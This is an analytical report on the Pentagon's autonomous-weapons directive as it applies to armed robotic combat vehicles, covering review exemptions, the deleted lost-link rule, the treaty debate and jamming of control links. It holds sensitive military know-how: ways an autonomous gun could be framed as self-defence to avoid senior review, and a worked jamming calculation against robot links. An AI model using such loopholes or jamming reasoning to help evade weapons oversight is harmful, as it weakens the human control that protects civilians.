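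A working group of officials from across the department supports the reviewers and can advise the Army on whether a robot needs review, but does not make the decision. Under the 2023 text, Pentagon purchasing rules must also require programmes to document any finding that a weapon is exempt from review. According to Scharre, the old purchasing process had "no box to check" on whether a weapon needed review.

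The definitions of formal development and fielding matter for prototypes. For major programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing process. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use and excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". Soldiers could therefore try out an autonomous mode on an early prototype at a range in Colorado without approval for either stage, although the general rules on design, testing and law would still apply. Sending the same prototype to a war zone for operational use would count as fielding, even if the Army still called the robot an experiment.

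It is hard to tell how strict the reviewers are in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. When Human Rights Watch and other groups raised the question in January 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since ordered yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

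Klare argues that the clearer criteria and new flow chart show weapon designers how to get approval, and so make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Scharre calls the chart "very helpful". They can both be right, since a clear procedure is easier to complete and harder to overlook. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

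Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks. They may target only materiel, meaning objects such as missiles and vehicles, as distinct from people.
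- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles", again against materiel targets only.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new and matters most for an armed robot. The Department of Defense's 2012 text exempted a supervised autonomous weapon from senior review only if it defended crewed bases or platforms. An autonomous gun that protected an uncrewed robot would therefore have needed the senior officials' approval.

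Scharre noticed that the new exemption also lacks a limit that applies to crewed vehicles, where the weapon must be for "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks. The drafters may have thought the word "defending" was enough, but without the limit it is unclear how far from the robot the defense can start or how immediate the threat must be.

An exempt weapon must still follow the rules on judgment, interfaces and testing and undergo a legal review. The Pentagon has been speeding up some of these approvals for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo the defense secretary signed on 28 September 2026. The memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and it stops services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use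 unless a material change creates a new risk. It does not change the directive, but it shortens the checks that a drone-defence gun on a robot would have to pass.

### Six versions of one robot

The following table uses the example of an RCV with one machine gun and a soldier in a control vehicle. It classifies, under the 2023 text, six ways of using the gun.

| Use of the gun | Category | Senior review? | Reason |
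|---|---|---|---|
| A gunner aims by camera and fires | Semi-autonomous at most | No | The gunner selects every target |
| Software points out possible targets to the gunner | Semi-autonomous | No | The gunner still selects |
| The link drops and the gun finishes a target the gunner had chosen | Semi-autonomous | No | The selection came before the link dropped |
| Software chooses enemy vehicles while a soldier supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, if the gun is used to attack | No exemption covers supervised attacks |
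| The supervised gun shoots down drones attacking the robot | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Paragraph 1.2.d(3) exempts defence of uncrewed vehicles against materiel |
| The same gun chooses and fires at people | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | People are not materiel |

The gun aimed by camera barely counts as semi-autonomous because its software only transmits the picture and commands. It still meets the literal definition because it can engage only targets an operator has chosen, and Human Rights Watch also treats remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous. The label makes no practical difference because neither manual nor semi-autonomous guns need senior review.

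Better target-suggestion software does not change a robot's category under the directive. A robot can therefore enter service without senior review even if its gunner approves nearly every suggestion within a second, as long as the choice is formally the gunner's.

If the link drops and a gun keeps firing on a target its operator chose, it stays semi-autonomous only if it does not lose that target and pick another. Guided missiles raise the same problem, and the directive's glossary counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if soldiers use them in ways that "maximize the probability" that their seekers find only the chosen targets. The definition therefore allows some risk that a semi-autonomous weapon will hit the wrong target.

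The hardest case is software that selects enemy vehicles as targets under human supervision. If the Army used it to attack a column of trucks, no exemption would apply and the robot would need both approvals. But vehicles are materiel, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is not limited to threats from drones and missiles. If an enemy armoured vehicle approached the robot and the software opened fire, the Army could describe this as the robot defending itself, even though the crew inside the enemy vehicle might die. The Army wanted RCVs to go ahead of its crewed armour and meet the enemy first, so it could describe many of their engagements this way. The drafters probably intended a narrower exemption, and the reviewers might reject such a claim, but they could do so only if the Army submitted the weapon for review.

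A gun that shoots down drones fits the exemption much better. The targets are objects, they are attacking the robot, and a soldier can stop the gun. Adding people to its list of targets removes the exemption, even if they are enemy soldiers trying to blow up the robot. The robot would then need senior review as a modified version of a weapon that never had one. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons are still allowed to target people after such a review. The 2012 text did not forbid this either. Targeting people does not by itself trigger a review, since a gunner who personally selects each target needs no special approval.

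### Adding an autonomous mode by software update

A software update alone can move a robot from one row of the table to another. If the Army bought a gunner-fired RCV through its ordinary approvals and an update added a mode in which the software selects vehicles to attack, the robot would need senior review before the mode entered formal development and again before fielding. This is because paragraph 1.2.c covers modifications of existing weapons and weapons with both kinds of mode, even if gunners use the old mode most of the time. Scharre cites the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as weapons with several such modes, and explains that any autonomous mode brings a weapon into the review unless another exemption applies. Kongsberg's patented design, with its "man-on-the-loop" mode, would fall under the same rule.

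The Department of Defense requires a new review of an approved weapon if changes to the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what the reviewers approved. Moving the robot from desert to city would probably require a new review, but retraining its recognition software on more pictures of the same trucks might not.

The rule depends on what the department *intends*, which leaves some uncertainty. If a robot's software could select targets but its designers had locked that function and nobody planned to use it, the Army could argue that the robot had no autonomous mode. Under a separate rule, commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A soldier would therefore need that approval to unlock the function in a war zone, even if the designers had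 never needed it.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the reissue to changes in the department and the world, and to the department's requirement to renew directives periodically. The new version keeps most of the policy, including the wording on human judgment, but several changes affect armed robots.

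| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| What the testing, training and tactics must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Autonomous mode on a semi-autonomous weapon | No explicit rule | Triggers review unless another exemption applies |
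| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed bases and platforms only | Uncrewed vehicles as well |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link | Must not choose new targets | No equivalent sentence |

Scharre, Klare and Human Rights Watch all point to the phrase "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. He is right about paragraph 1.2.a, but under Section 3 testing is still meant to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated. The softer phrase is more realistic, because testers cannot prove that a robot will never misidentify a truck.

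Human Rights Watch also criticised the new definition of an "unintended engagement". The old one covered force that resulted in damage to people or objects the operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers force *against* them. It feared that a strike that hit its intended target but damaged nearby civilian infrastructure would no longer count. This fear seems overstated, because both definitions also include unacceptable collateral damage. The Pentagon official at the briefing said the department had meant to broaden the definition.

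The change from "determination" to "identification" has attracted less attention. Selecting a target meant deciding to attack it in the 2012 directive, but in the 2023 version it means picking the target out for attack, which is closer to what recognition software does when it draws a box around a truck. The new wording probably changes little, because the semi-autonomous category still depends on the operator deciding which targets to select.

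### The rule on lost communications

Paragraph 4.c(1) of the 2012 version covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms like the RCV. It required that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon not select and engage any target that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. A robot could keep firing at a truck its gunner had chosen, but could not move on to another one.

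The 2023 text drops this rule. The paragraph that replaced it, 1.2.d(1), exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review and does not mention communications. The rules on design and testing, the review criteria and the glossary contain no substitute. The definition of "failure" still mentions jamming and degraded communications, as it did in 2012. Scharre's comment on the replacement paragraph covers only autonomous modes, and Human Rights Watch does not list the deletion among the revisions it criticises. The department's announcement does not explain the deletion.

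The drafters may have considered the 2012 rule unnecessary. A gun that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops is an autonomous weapon under either text. If its designers intended that behaviour, the 2023 directive requires senior review unless another exemption applies. The 2012 rule was also only a condition for avoiding senior review, so the Army could have asked the senior officials to approve a robot that did not meet it.

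Even so, the deletion makes two practical differences. The old sentence gave engineers and testers a specific requirement for when the link fails. They could cut the radio, drive a second truck past the robot and check that the gun did not fire at it. Testers could still run that trial, but no sentence in the 2023 directive specifically requires the gun to pass it. Under the 2023 text, a gun that picked a new target by mistake would have *failed*, and the department must reduce the probability of such failures to an "acceptable" level.

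The other difference concerns the supervised gun that shoots down drones. The old lost-link rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, but in 2012 an autonomous gun on an uncrewed robot needed senior review anyway, so the reviewers could have asked what it did under jamming. The gun is now exempt from that review, so no senior official has to ask. An enemy could jam the robot's radio during a drone attack, leaving the gun to fire without a supervisor when it has the most targets.

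The definition of an operator-supervised weapon offers some protection, because it requires that the operator be able to stop the weapon even during a failure, which jamming can cause. On this reading, a gun that keeps choosing targets after its supervisor loses the link does not qualify as supervised and cannot use the exemption. The Army could respond that the gun was *designed* to let its operator intervene, and that continuing to shoot at drones without a link was intended, not a failure. The first reading fits the purpose of supervision better, but the 2023 text does not rule out the second.

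## Three positions on robots that choose their own targets

When the Department of Defense reissued its directive in 2023, it dropped the sentence that barred a gunner-fired robot from choosing new targets after losing its radio link. People disagree about what such a robot should do. Some officers and politicians want a person to decide every engagement, so a robot without a link would hold its fire. Some analysts and military planners expect jamming and the speed of combat to force armies to let machines select targets. The Red Cross and disarmament campaigners want binding law that forbids machines from selecting people as targets. The first two groups can both cite the Pentagon. Its officials promised a human in the loop in June 2026, two months after it approved a targeting doctrine that foresees fully autonomous systems.

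### A soldier decides every engagement

Coffman objected in 2020 to "the machine deciding", and politicians have since given moral reasons for the same view. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, told NOTUS in June 2026 that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Senator Gallego argued that taking people out of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

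Anthropic, an AI developer run by Dario Amodei, has made a more technical case. The Pentagon uses its software on classified networks. According to NDTV, the two came into conflict because Anthropic insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better software could resolve the concern about reliability, but it would not answer Gillibrand's argument.

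Because a soldier must make the decision to fire, the gun must not start a new engagement when it loses its link to the soldier, who can no longer see the road or decide to shoot at anything on it. If the soldier selected a truck a second before jamming cut the link, the 2012 directive let the gun finish that attack. A stricter rule would stop it, because the soldier can no longer call off the shot.

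Holding fire is less dangerous with a robot than with a tank. A tank crew that can't shoot may die, whereas a robot that doesn't fire may be destroyed, a loss the Army was prepared to accept for at least its light model. The danger grows if crewed vehicles behind the robot are relying on its gun.

The risk of friendly fire is another reason for a robot to stop shooting when its link is jammed. The Army wanted RCVs to work ahead of its crewed armour and on its flanks, so friendly vehicles would often be within range of the robots' guns. The crew of the control vehicle can follow where those vehicles are going, but the robot gets their positions over the jammed link. If it kept choosing targets, it would be relying on old positions, and a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres in a minute. The robot's cameras might still recognise the vehicle as friendly, but if the robot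 held its fire, the vehicle's safety wouldn't depend on that.

Commanders also have to trust a weapon before they will use it. The three SWORDS robots in Iraq could not choose targets, but senior leaders still kept them in fixed positions because of safety worries, according to an executive at the manufacturer. If a robot never fires unless a soldier authorizes it, the infantry beside it have a simple rule to rely on. Commanders' caution could also suggest that no strict rule is necessary. Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration put in charge of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS he was less worried about the coming revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He still wanted Congress to write the central role of the human decision into law.

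The remaining argument is about who answers for a mistake. If a gunner fires on a farm truck, investigators can ask what the gunner saw and why it looked hostile. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", and the targeting doctrine also holds commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use. A government can assign responsibility this way however autonomous the weapon is. People who want a soldier to decide each shot add that whoever answers for the shot should also have chosen the target, whereas a commander who sent out a self-targeting gun would have to answer for firing on a truck that nobody looked at.

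The Pentagon's public statements in 2026 seem to support this camp. In June, officials told Bloomberg and NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". They also told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

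These statements commit the department to less than they seem to. Officials did not define "critical", so the term might cover the decision to send out a robot but not each shot it fires. The sentence about selecting and striking covers only the department's current tools. The official who spoke to NOTUS claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive allows weapons that select targets without an operator once senior officials have approved them. None of the statements covers a robot whose operator has lost contact with it.

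### Machines will have to select targets

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, call the radio link a "tether" and the one critical weakness shared by today's uncrewed systems, including ground robots. If an enemy cuts the link, they write, most of these machines become "scrap". A drone that loses its link falls out of the sky, while an RCV would sit still, unable to fire, until the link came back. Bondar and Mande conclude that future machines must be able to take a goal from a person and then plan the route, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it.

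The strongest version of this argument concerns how an enemy would respond to a hold-fire rule. An enemy who knew that every American robot stopped shooting when it lost contact would have good reason to begin each attack by jamming. One jammer could then stop all the robots in its range from firing, at little cost, when the troops behind them most needed their fire.

The argument from speed appears in the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to shoot at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision is unclassified but unreleased, and what the public knows of it comes from a Bloomberg report that June. A new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It describes current practice as a person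 initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". These arrangements are informally called having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop", while in a completely autonomous system the human would be "out of the loop". The chapter also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

These passages are a forecast and do not authorize any unit to field such a weapon. They also cover targeting in general, not ground robots specifically. For a ground robot, the argument from speed is strongest for fast targets such as attacking drones. It is much weaker for a truck approaching a roadblock, where the case for autonomy has to rest on the risk of jamming.

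Bondar and Mande make a separate argument, that remote control takes too many people. They say a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine occupies three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. "Software is the only way out," they write. The Army had the same problem in its 2024 exercises with RCVs. But much of that work is driving and watching, which software could take over without choosing targets.

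People who hold this view see it as more urgent because of rivalry with other armies. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that policy must account for what adversaries are doing. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said military procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Bondar and Mande argue that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine, that the United States cannot keep up "by deliberating", and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

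The strongest version of this argument is that an army that refuses to let machines select targets will lose to one that doesn't. Bondar and Mande make a milder recommendation, that the US military experiment with autonomy now in its own training and exercises, under conditions it controls. They also want the directive to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons, which would put more systems under its rules. They are not entirely consistent about Russia, writing that no one has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They may mean that Russian drones can pick a target but cannot yet plan and carry out a whole mission.

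Some supporters of autonomy also say it would spare lives. Bondar and Mande think sending machines to the front and pulling people back makes moral as well as economic sense. They point to the rescue of two American airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft. Russia's delegate told a UN meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does under humanitarian law. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent errors, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would give people better information without requiring a machine to choose anything.

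The doctrine also warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. Forces must "avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automated targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Yet the doctrine also foresees completely autonomous systems. A commander using one could meet the oversight requirement only if people did the checking before the machine went out or after it returned.

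### No machine selects a person

Two of the best-known advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons are António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, they wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

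One of their arguments concerns human dignity. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The objection applies even if the machine never makes a mistake, because it concerns who decides that someone should die. Artillery crews also kill people they never see, as a critic could point out, but someone has decided to attack those people in that place. A self-targeting gun fires at whoever matches a general description.

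The duty to distinguish fighters from civilians is a more practical reason. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A man walking towards the robot with a rifle could be an enemy soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender. What he is doing and what has happened nearby may matter more than what he looks like. Spoljaric argued, in a speech reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, that losing control over force would endanger people's ability to make the judgments this law requires and to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack.

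Robots that choose their own targets also leave a gap in responsibility. Guterres and Spoljaric warned of a world in which accountability is "increasingly elusive". Suppose a self-targeting gun kills the farmer. The soldier who switched it on did not choose him, the commander did not foresee his death, and the programmers may have worked years earlier in another country. A war-crimes conviction generally requires proof that the accused acted with intent or knowledge, which may be true of none of these people. The Pentagon says the chain of command is responsible, but that doesn't mean a court could convict anyone in it.

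The ICRC doesn't ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes two tiers:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, including those that target people directly and those whose effects are unpredictable.
- Limits on the rest, covering the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of use.

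Under these rules, an RCV that shot down drones by itself could be legal, and so could one that attacked tanks in a limited area. One that chose and fired at infantry would be illegal everywhere. The 2023 directive also distinguishes people from objects, but only to decide which weapons can skip senior review. The ICRC's distinction is hard to justify on dignity alone, because a gun that selects a tank will probably kill its crew, and it is unclear why a soldier inside a tank deserves less protection than one beside it. The practical argument is stronger, since an enemy tank is a military object whoever is inside, while a person's status depends much more on context.

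Campaigners want the law soon because the practice is not yet established. In August 2026, experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that no one had confirmed a case of fully autonomous weapons directly targeting people, and the manufacturer has disputed the claims about Kargu-2 drones in Libya. The ICRC cites as a precedent the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before armies used the lasers widely. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International also argued for limits before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

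### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed the rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. An expert group of national delegations agreed on a text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript with no official status. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of war applies, requires human control and judgment to ensure compliance with that law, and lists measures on risk and accountability.

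Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability or explainability. In den Bosch said the risk measures still depend on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Austria's delegate said the result was well below the country's expectations but still wanted to negotiate a treaty based on it.

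The expert group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a machine can do, while the 2023 directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair said that delegations had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. An RCV whose makers had locked its target-selection software might therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the group's description.

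The two texts are closer on groups of targets. According to the chair, soldiers have chosen the target if they identified a particular formation themselves, but the weapon is autonomous if they give it only a category and it determines which objects fit. The directive's glossary makes nearly the same distinction.

The convention's members then met from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to begin negotiating a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that they should. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in support halfway through the meeting, up from 76 in September. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could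 have blocked it.

The meeting ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate such a treaty. Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of war "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

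No treaty specifically regulates these weapons yet, and a future one would limit Army robots only if the United States joined it.

### Approving a target, an area and a time limit in advance

The middle position is that a person may set limits in advance, rather than approving every shot or letting the machine choose targets freely. The person approves a target or a kind of target, an area and a time, and the gun may fire within those limits even if the communications link fails.

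People hold this view for opposite reasons. The ICRC proposes such limits as its second tier, to keep human control over autonomous weapons that it doesn't propose to ban. Turkey's delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that the text did not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The delegate added that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. The 2023 directive's limits of time and area also fit this view, though they can be very wide.

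An advance approval means more when its limits are narrow. Suppose an officer looks over a stretch of road, sees only enemy trucks, and allows the gun to fire at trucks there. If the approval lasts one minute, a truck going 30 kilometres an hour can reach the road only from within 500 metres, so the officer may have seen everything the gun could shoot at. If it lasts an hour, trucks can arrive from 30 kilometres away, and the officer has approved firing at vehicles nobody has looked at. A long approval may still be reasonable where there is no civilian traffic.

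The table applies the positions to an RCV whose link has just failed. The entries are inferences from general statements, since most of the people who made those statements were not writing about ground robots.

| What the robot does without a link | A soldier decides every engagement | Machines will have to select targets | No machine selects a person | Limits approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
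| Holds its fire | Required | Gives the enemy an easy way to disarm it | Allowed | Required outside the limits |
| Finishes attacking a truck the soldier chose | Disputed among supporters | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed within the limits |
| Chooses enemy tanks in a set area for one hour | Forbidden | Wanted | Allowed, if the limits are tight enough | Allowed |
| Chooses and fires at enemy infantry | Forbidden | Not ruled out | Forbidden | Depends on whether the limits may include people |

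The third row shows that the ICRC could accept a robot that the first camp would forbid. Gillibrand and Guterres can use similar language about conscience and still disagree about a gun that attacks empty vehicles. The middle view allows more than one answer in the last row. Turkey's statement has no exception for people, while the ICRC would ban targeting them and also require limits set in advance.

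### Where the positions part

The disagreement about the radio link is partly about engineering. If an Army radio can keep even a low-bandwidth connection through heavy jamming, a soldier could keep approving shots, and the strongest reason to let an RCV choose targets would be much weaker. If enemies can cut the link whenever they like, a hold-fire rule would leave the robot unable to fire when its unit most needed it.

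Target recognition matters to all sides. The case for relying on software under jamming requires software that can recognise lawful targets on a cluttered battlefield. That ability would also weaken Anthropic's objection and the ICRC's concern about telling fighters from civilians, but it would not affect the argument from dignity.

The value of a soldier's approval depends on how well the soldier can judge the target. If a gunner has seconds to judge a picture that software has already labelled, requiring approval may prevent few mistakes, and a semi-autonomous gun may differ less from an autonomous one in practice than on paper.

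The camps also differ over how far to rely on policy. Horowitz trusts the military to field only reliable weapons, and Pentagon officials point to their directive. Gillibrand wants some of the directive's requirements written into US law, while the ICRC wants international rules that no single government can rewrite.

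## Whether the control link can survive jamming

The case for letting robots choose targets under jamming depends on how often control links break, how long they stay broken, and whether a soldier could stay connected some other way. Few figures are available. The US Army has published control distances, a Russian researcher counted lost links in Syria, and Ukrainian units mostly describe their lost links without giving numbers.

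### Why ground links break more easily

A drone flying at 100 metres usually has a clear line to its operator's antenna. A ground robot's antenna is only a few metres up, so a ridge, a row of houses or a wood can come between the robot and its control vehicle. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers the robots fairly simple and communication the hardest part. He says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that terrain, buildings and tree lines constantly interfere with the signal.

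Low antennas also lose signal strength on open ground. In free air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of it. Near the ground, waves that bounce off the earth partly cancel those that travel straight, and at longer ranges received power falls with roughly the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves only about a sixteenth.

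The link carries far more data from the robot than to it. A command to fire takes perhaps a few hundred bits, while live video from several cameras takes millions of bits a second. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that Ukraine's satellite terminals often provide as little as 10 megabits a second, which gives operators poor video.

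### What jamming does to the link and the gunner

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the link uses. Its effect depends on how strong the noise is compared with the signal at the receiving antenna. An RCV ahead of its control vehicle is closer to the enemy, so its antenna, which receives the soldier's commands, gets more noise than the control vehicle's antenna, which receives the video.

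Suppose an RCV is 2 kilometres ahead of its control vehicle and a jammer is 1 kilometre beyond the RCV. The two vehicles transmit at 2 watts and the jammer at 1,000 watts, all in the same 10-megahertz band, and received power falls with the fourth power of distance. Claude Shannon's formula gives a channel's maximum data rate as C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the signal power and N the noise power.

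| | Commands to the robot | Video to the control vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the sender | 2 km | 2 km |
| Distance from the jammer | 1 km | 3 km |
| Noise compared with signal | 8,000 times stronger | About 100 times stronger |
| Most data the link could carry | About 1.8 kilobits a second | About 145 kilobits a second |

Real radios carry less data than these theoretical limits allow. The video limit is about a seventieth of the rate that gives Ukrainian operators a poor picture, so live video would fail. Steering the gun by hand needs a steady stream of commands and would probably fail too. But a short coded message such as "approved" or "stop" might get through.

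Jamming can slow a link well before the link fails, because many radios resend data that arrives damaged. If the gunner's picture is half a second old, a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour is about 4 metres from where it appears on the screen. Tracking software like Wingman's can correct the aim, but the command to stop firing still has to cross the link. If that command arrived half a second late, a machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute would fire five more rounds.

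### Control distances in Army tests

At Fort Carson in 2020, soldiers in Bradleys controlled the converted M113s from up to 2,000 metres away but struggled to reach that far in dense forest, according to Lacdan. For the next phase, the developers planned a drone and a longer-range radio. Lacdan's account mentions no jamming, so 2,000 metres is probably the range the radios reached without enemy interference.

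The 2024 exercises provide less evidence. Lacdan reported that the platoon needed its third control vehicle partly "to operate across different nets", meaning separate radio networks. That suggests the crews had trouble handling all their radio traffic, but Lacdan didn't report how often a robot lost contact.

Rivero's experience suggests that American ground robots often lost contact even without a sophisticated enemy. In Afghanistan in 2013, he drove a Talon every day, the robot on which SWORDS was based. Communication failed regularly, especially when a building or ditch blocked the line of sight, and these failures were the most common reason his team's missions failed. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

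### Russia's Uran-9 in Syria

The most detailed public count of lost links on an armed ground robot comes from Russia's tests in Syria of the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018.

Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports that operators could control the robot from an average of only 300 to 500 metres away among low-rise buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Btvtinfo (2019), a blog on armoured vehicles, gives the same figures in its English rendering of the findings, as does an account by the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington policy institute. All three draw on Anisimov's report, so their agreement confirms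 what he reported but not that he counted correctly.

The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* gives the official control range as 1.8 miles (about 2.9 kilometres), so the robot achieved only 10 to 17% of its official range among buildings. The article attributes the lost links to hills, buildings and other terrain, and does not mention jamming.

Calculating a failure rate from the 19 failures requires the total hours of operation, which are missing. It is also unclear what "loss of control" meant, though The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* infers that the robot stopped working. The two long failures still matter most to a commander because, at the reported maximum lengths, they total three hours, compared with 17 minutes for the 17 short ones.

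### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. The robots mainly carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay or clear mines, but some carry machine guns. Operators connect to them by satellite, radio, fibre-optic cable or airborne relay, depending on the terrain and the jamming.

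Satellite terminals have made the biggest difference. A robot's terminal points at the sky, so hills and houses block its signal less than they block a radio signal along the ground. In Ukraine these are mostly terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that they have kept robots connected for far longer than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Noone that Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming but resists it by switching quickly between frequencies.

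The best-known case is a Droid TW 12.7, a robot with a heavy machine gun. A spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said it held an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with its operator some 10 kilometres away. Drones watched the area, and the operator fired once they had confirmed a threat, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The unit says the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough, but the published accounts include no confirmation from outside the Ukrainian army. In The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*, an executive at DevDroid, which makes the robot, spoke of operators 50 kilometres away.

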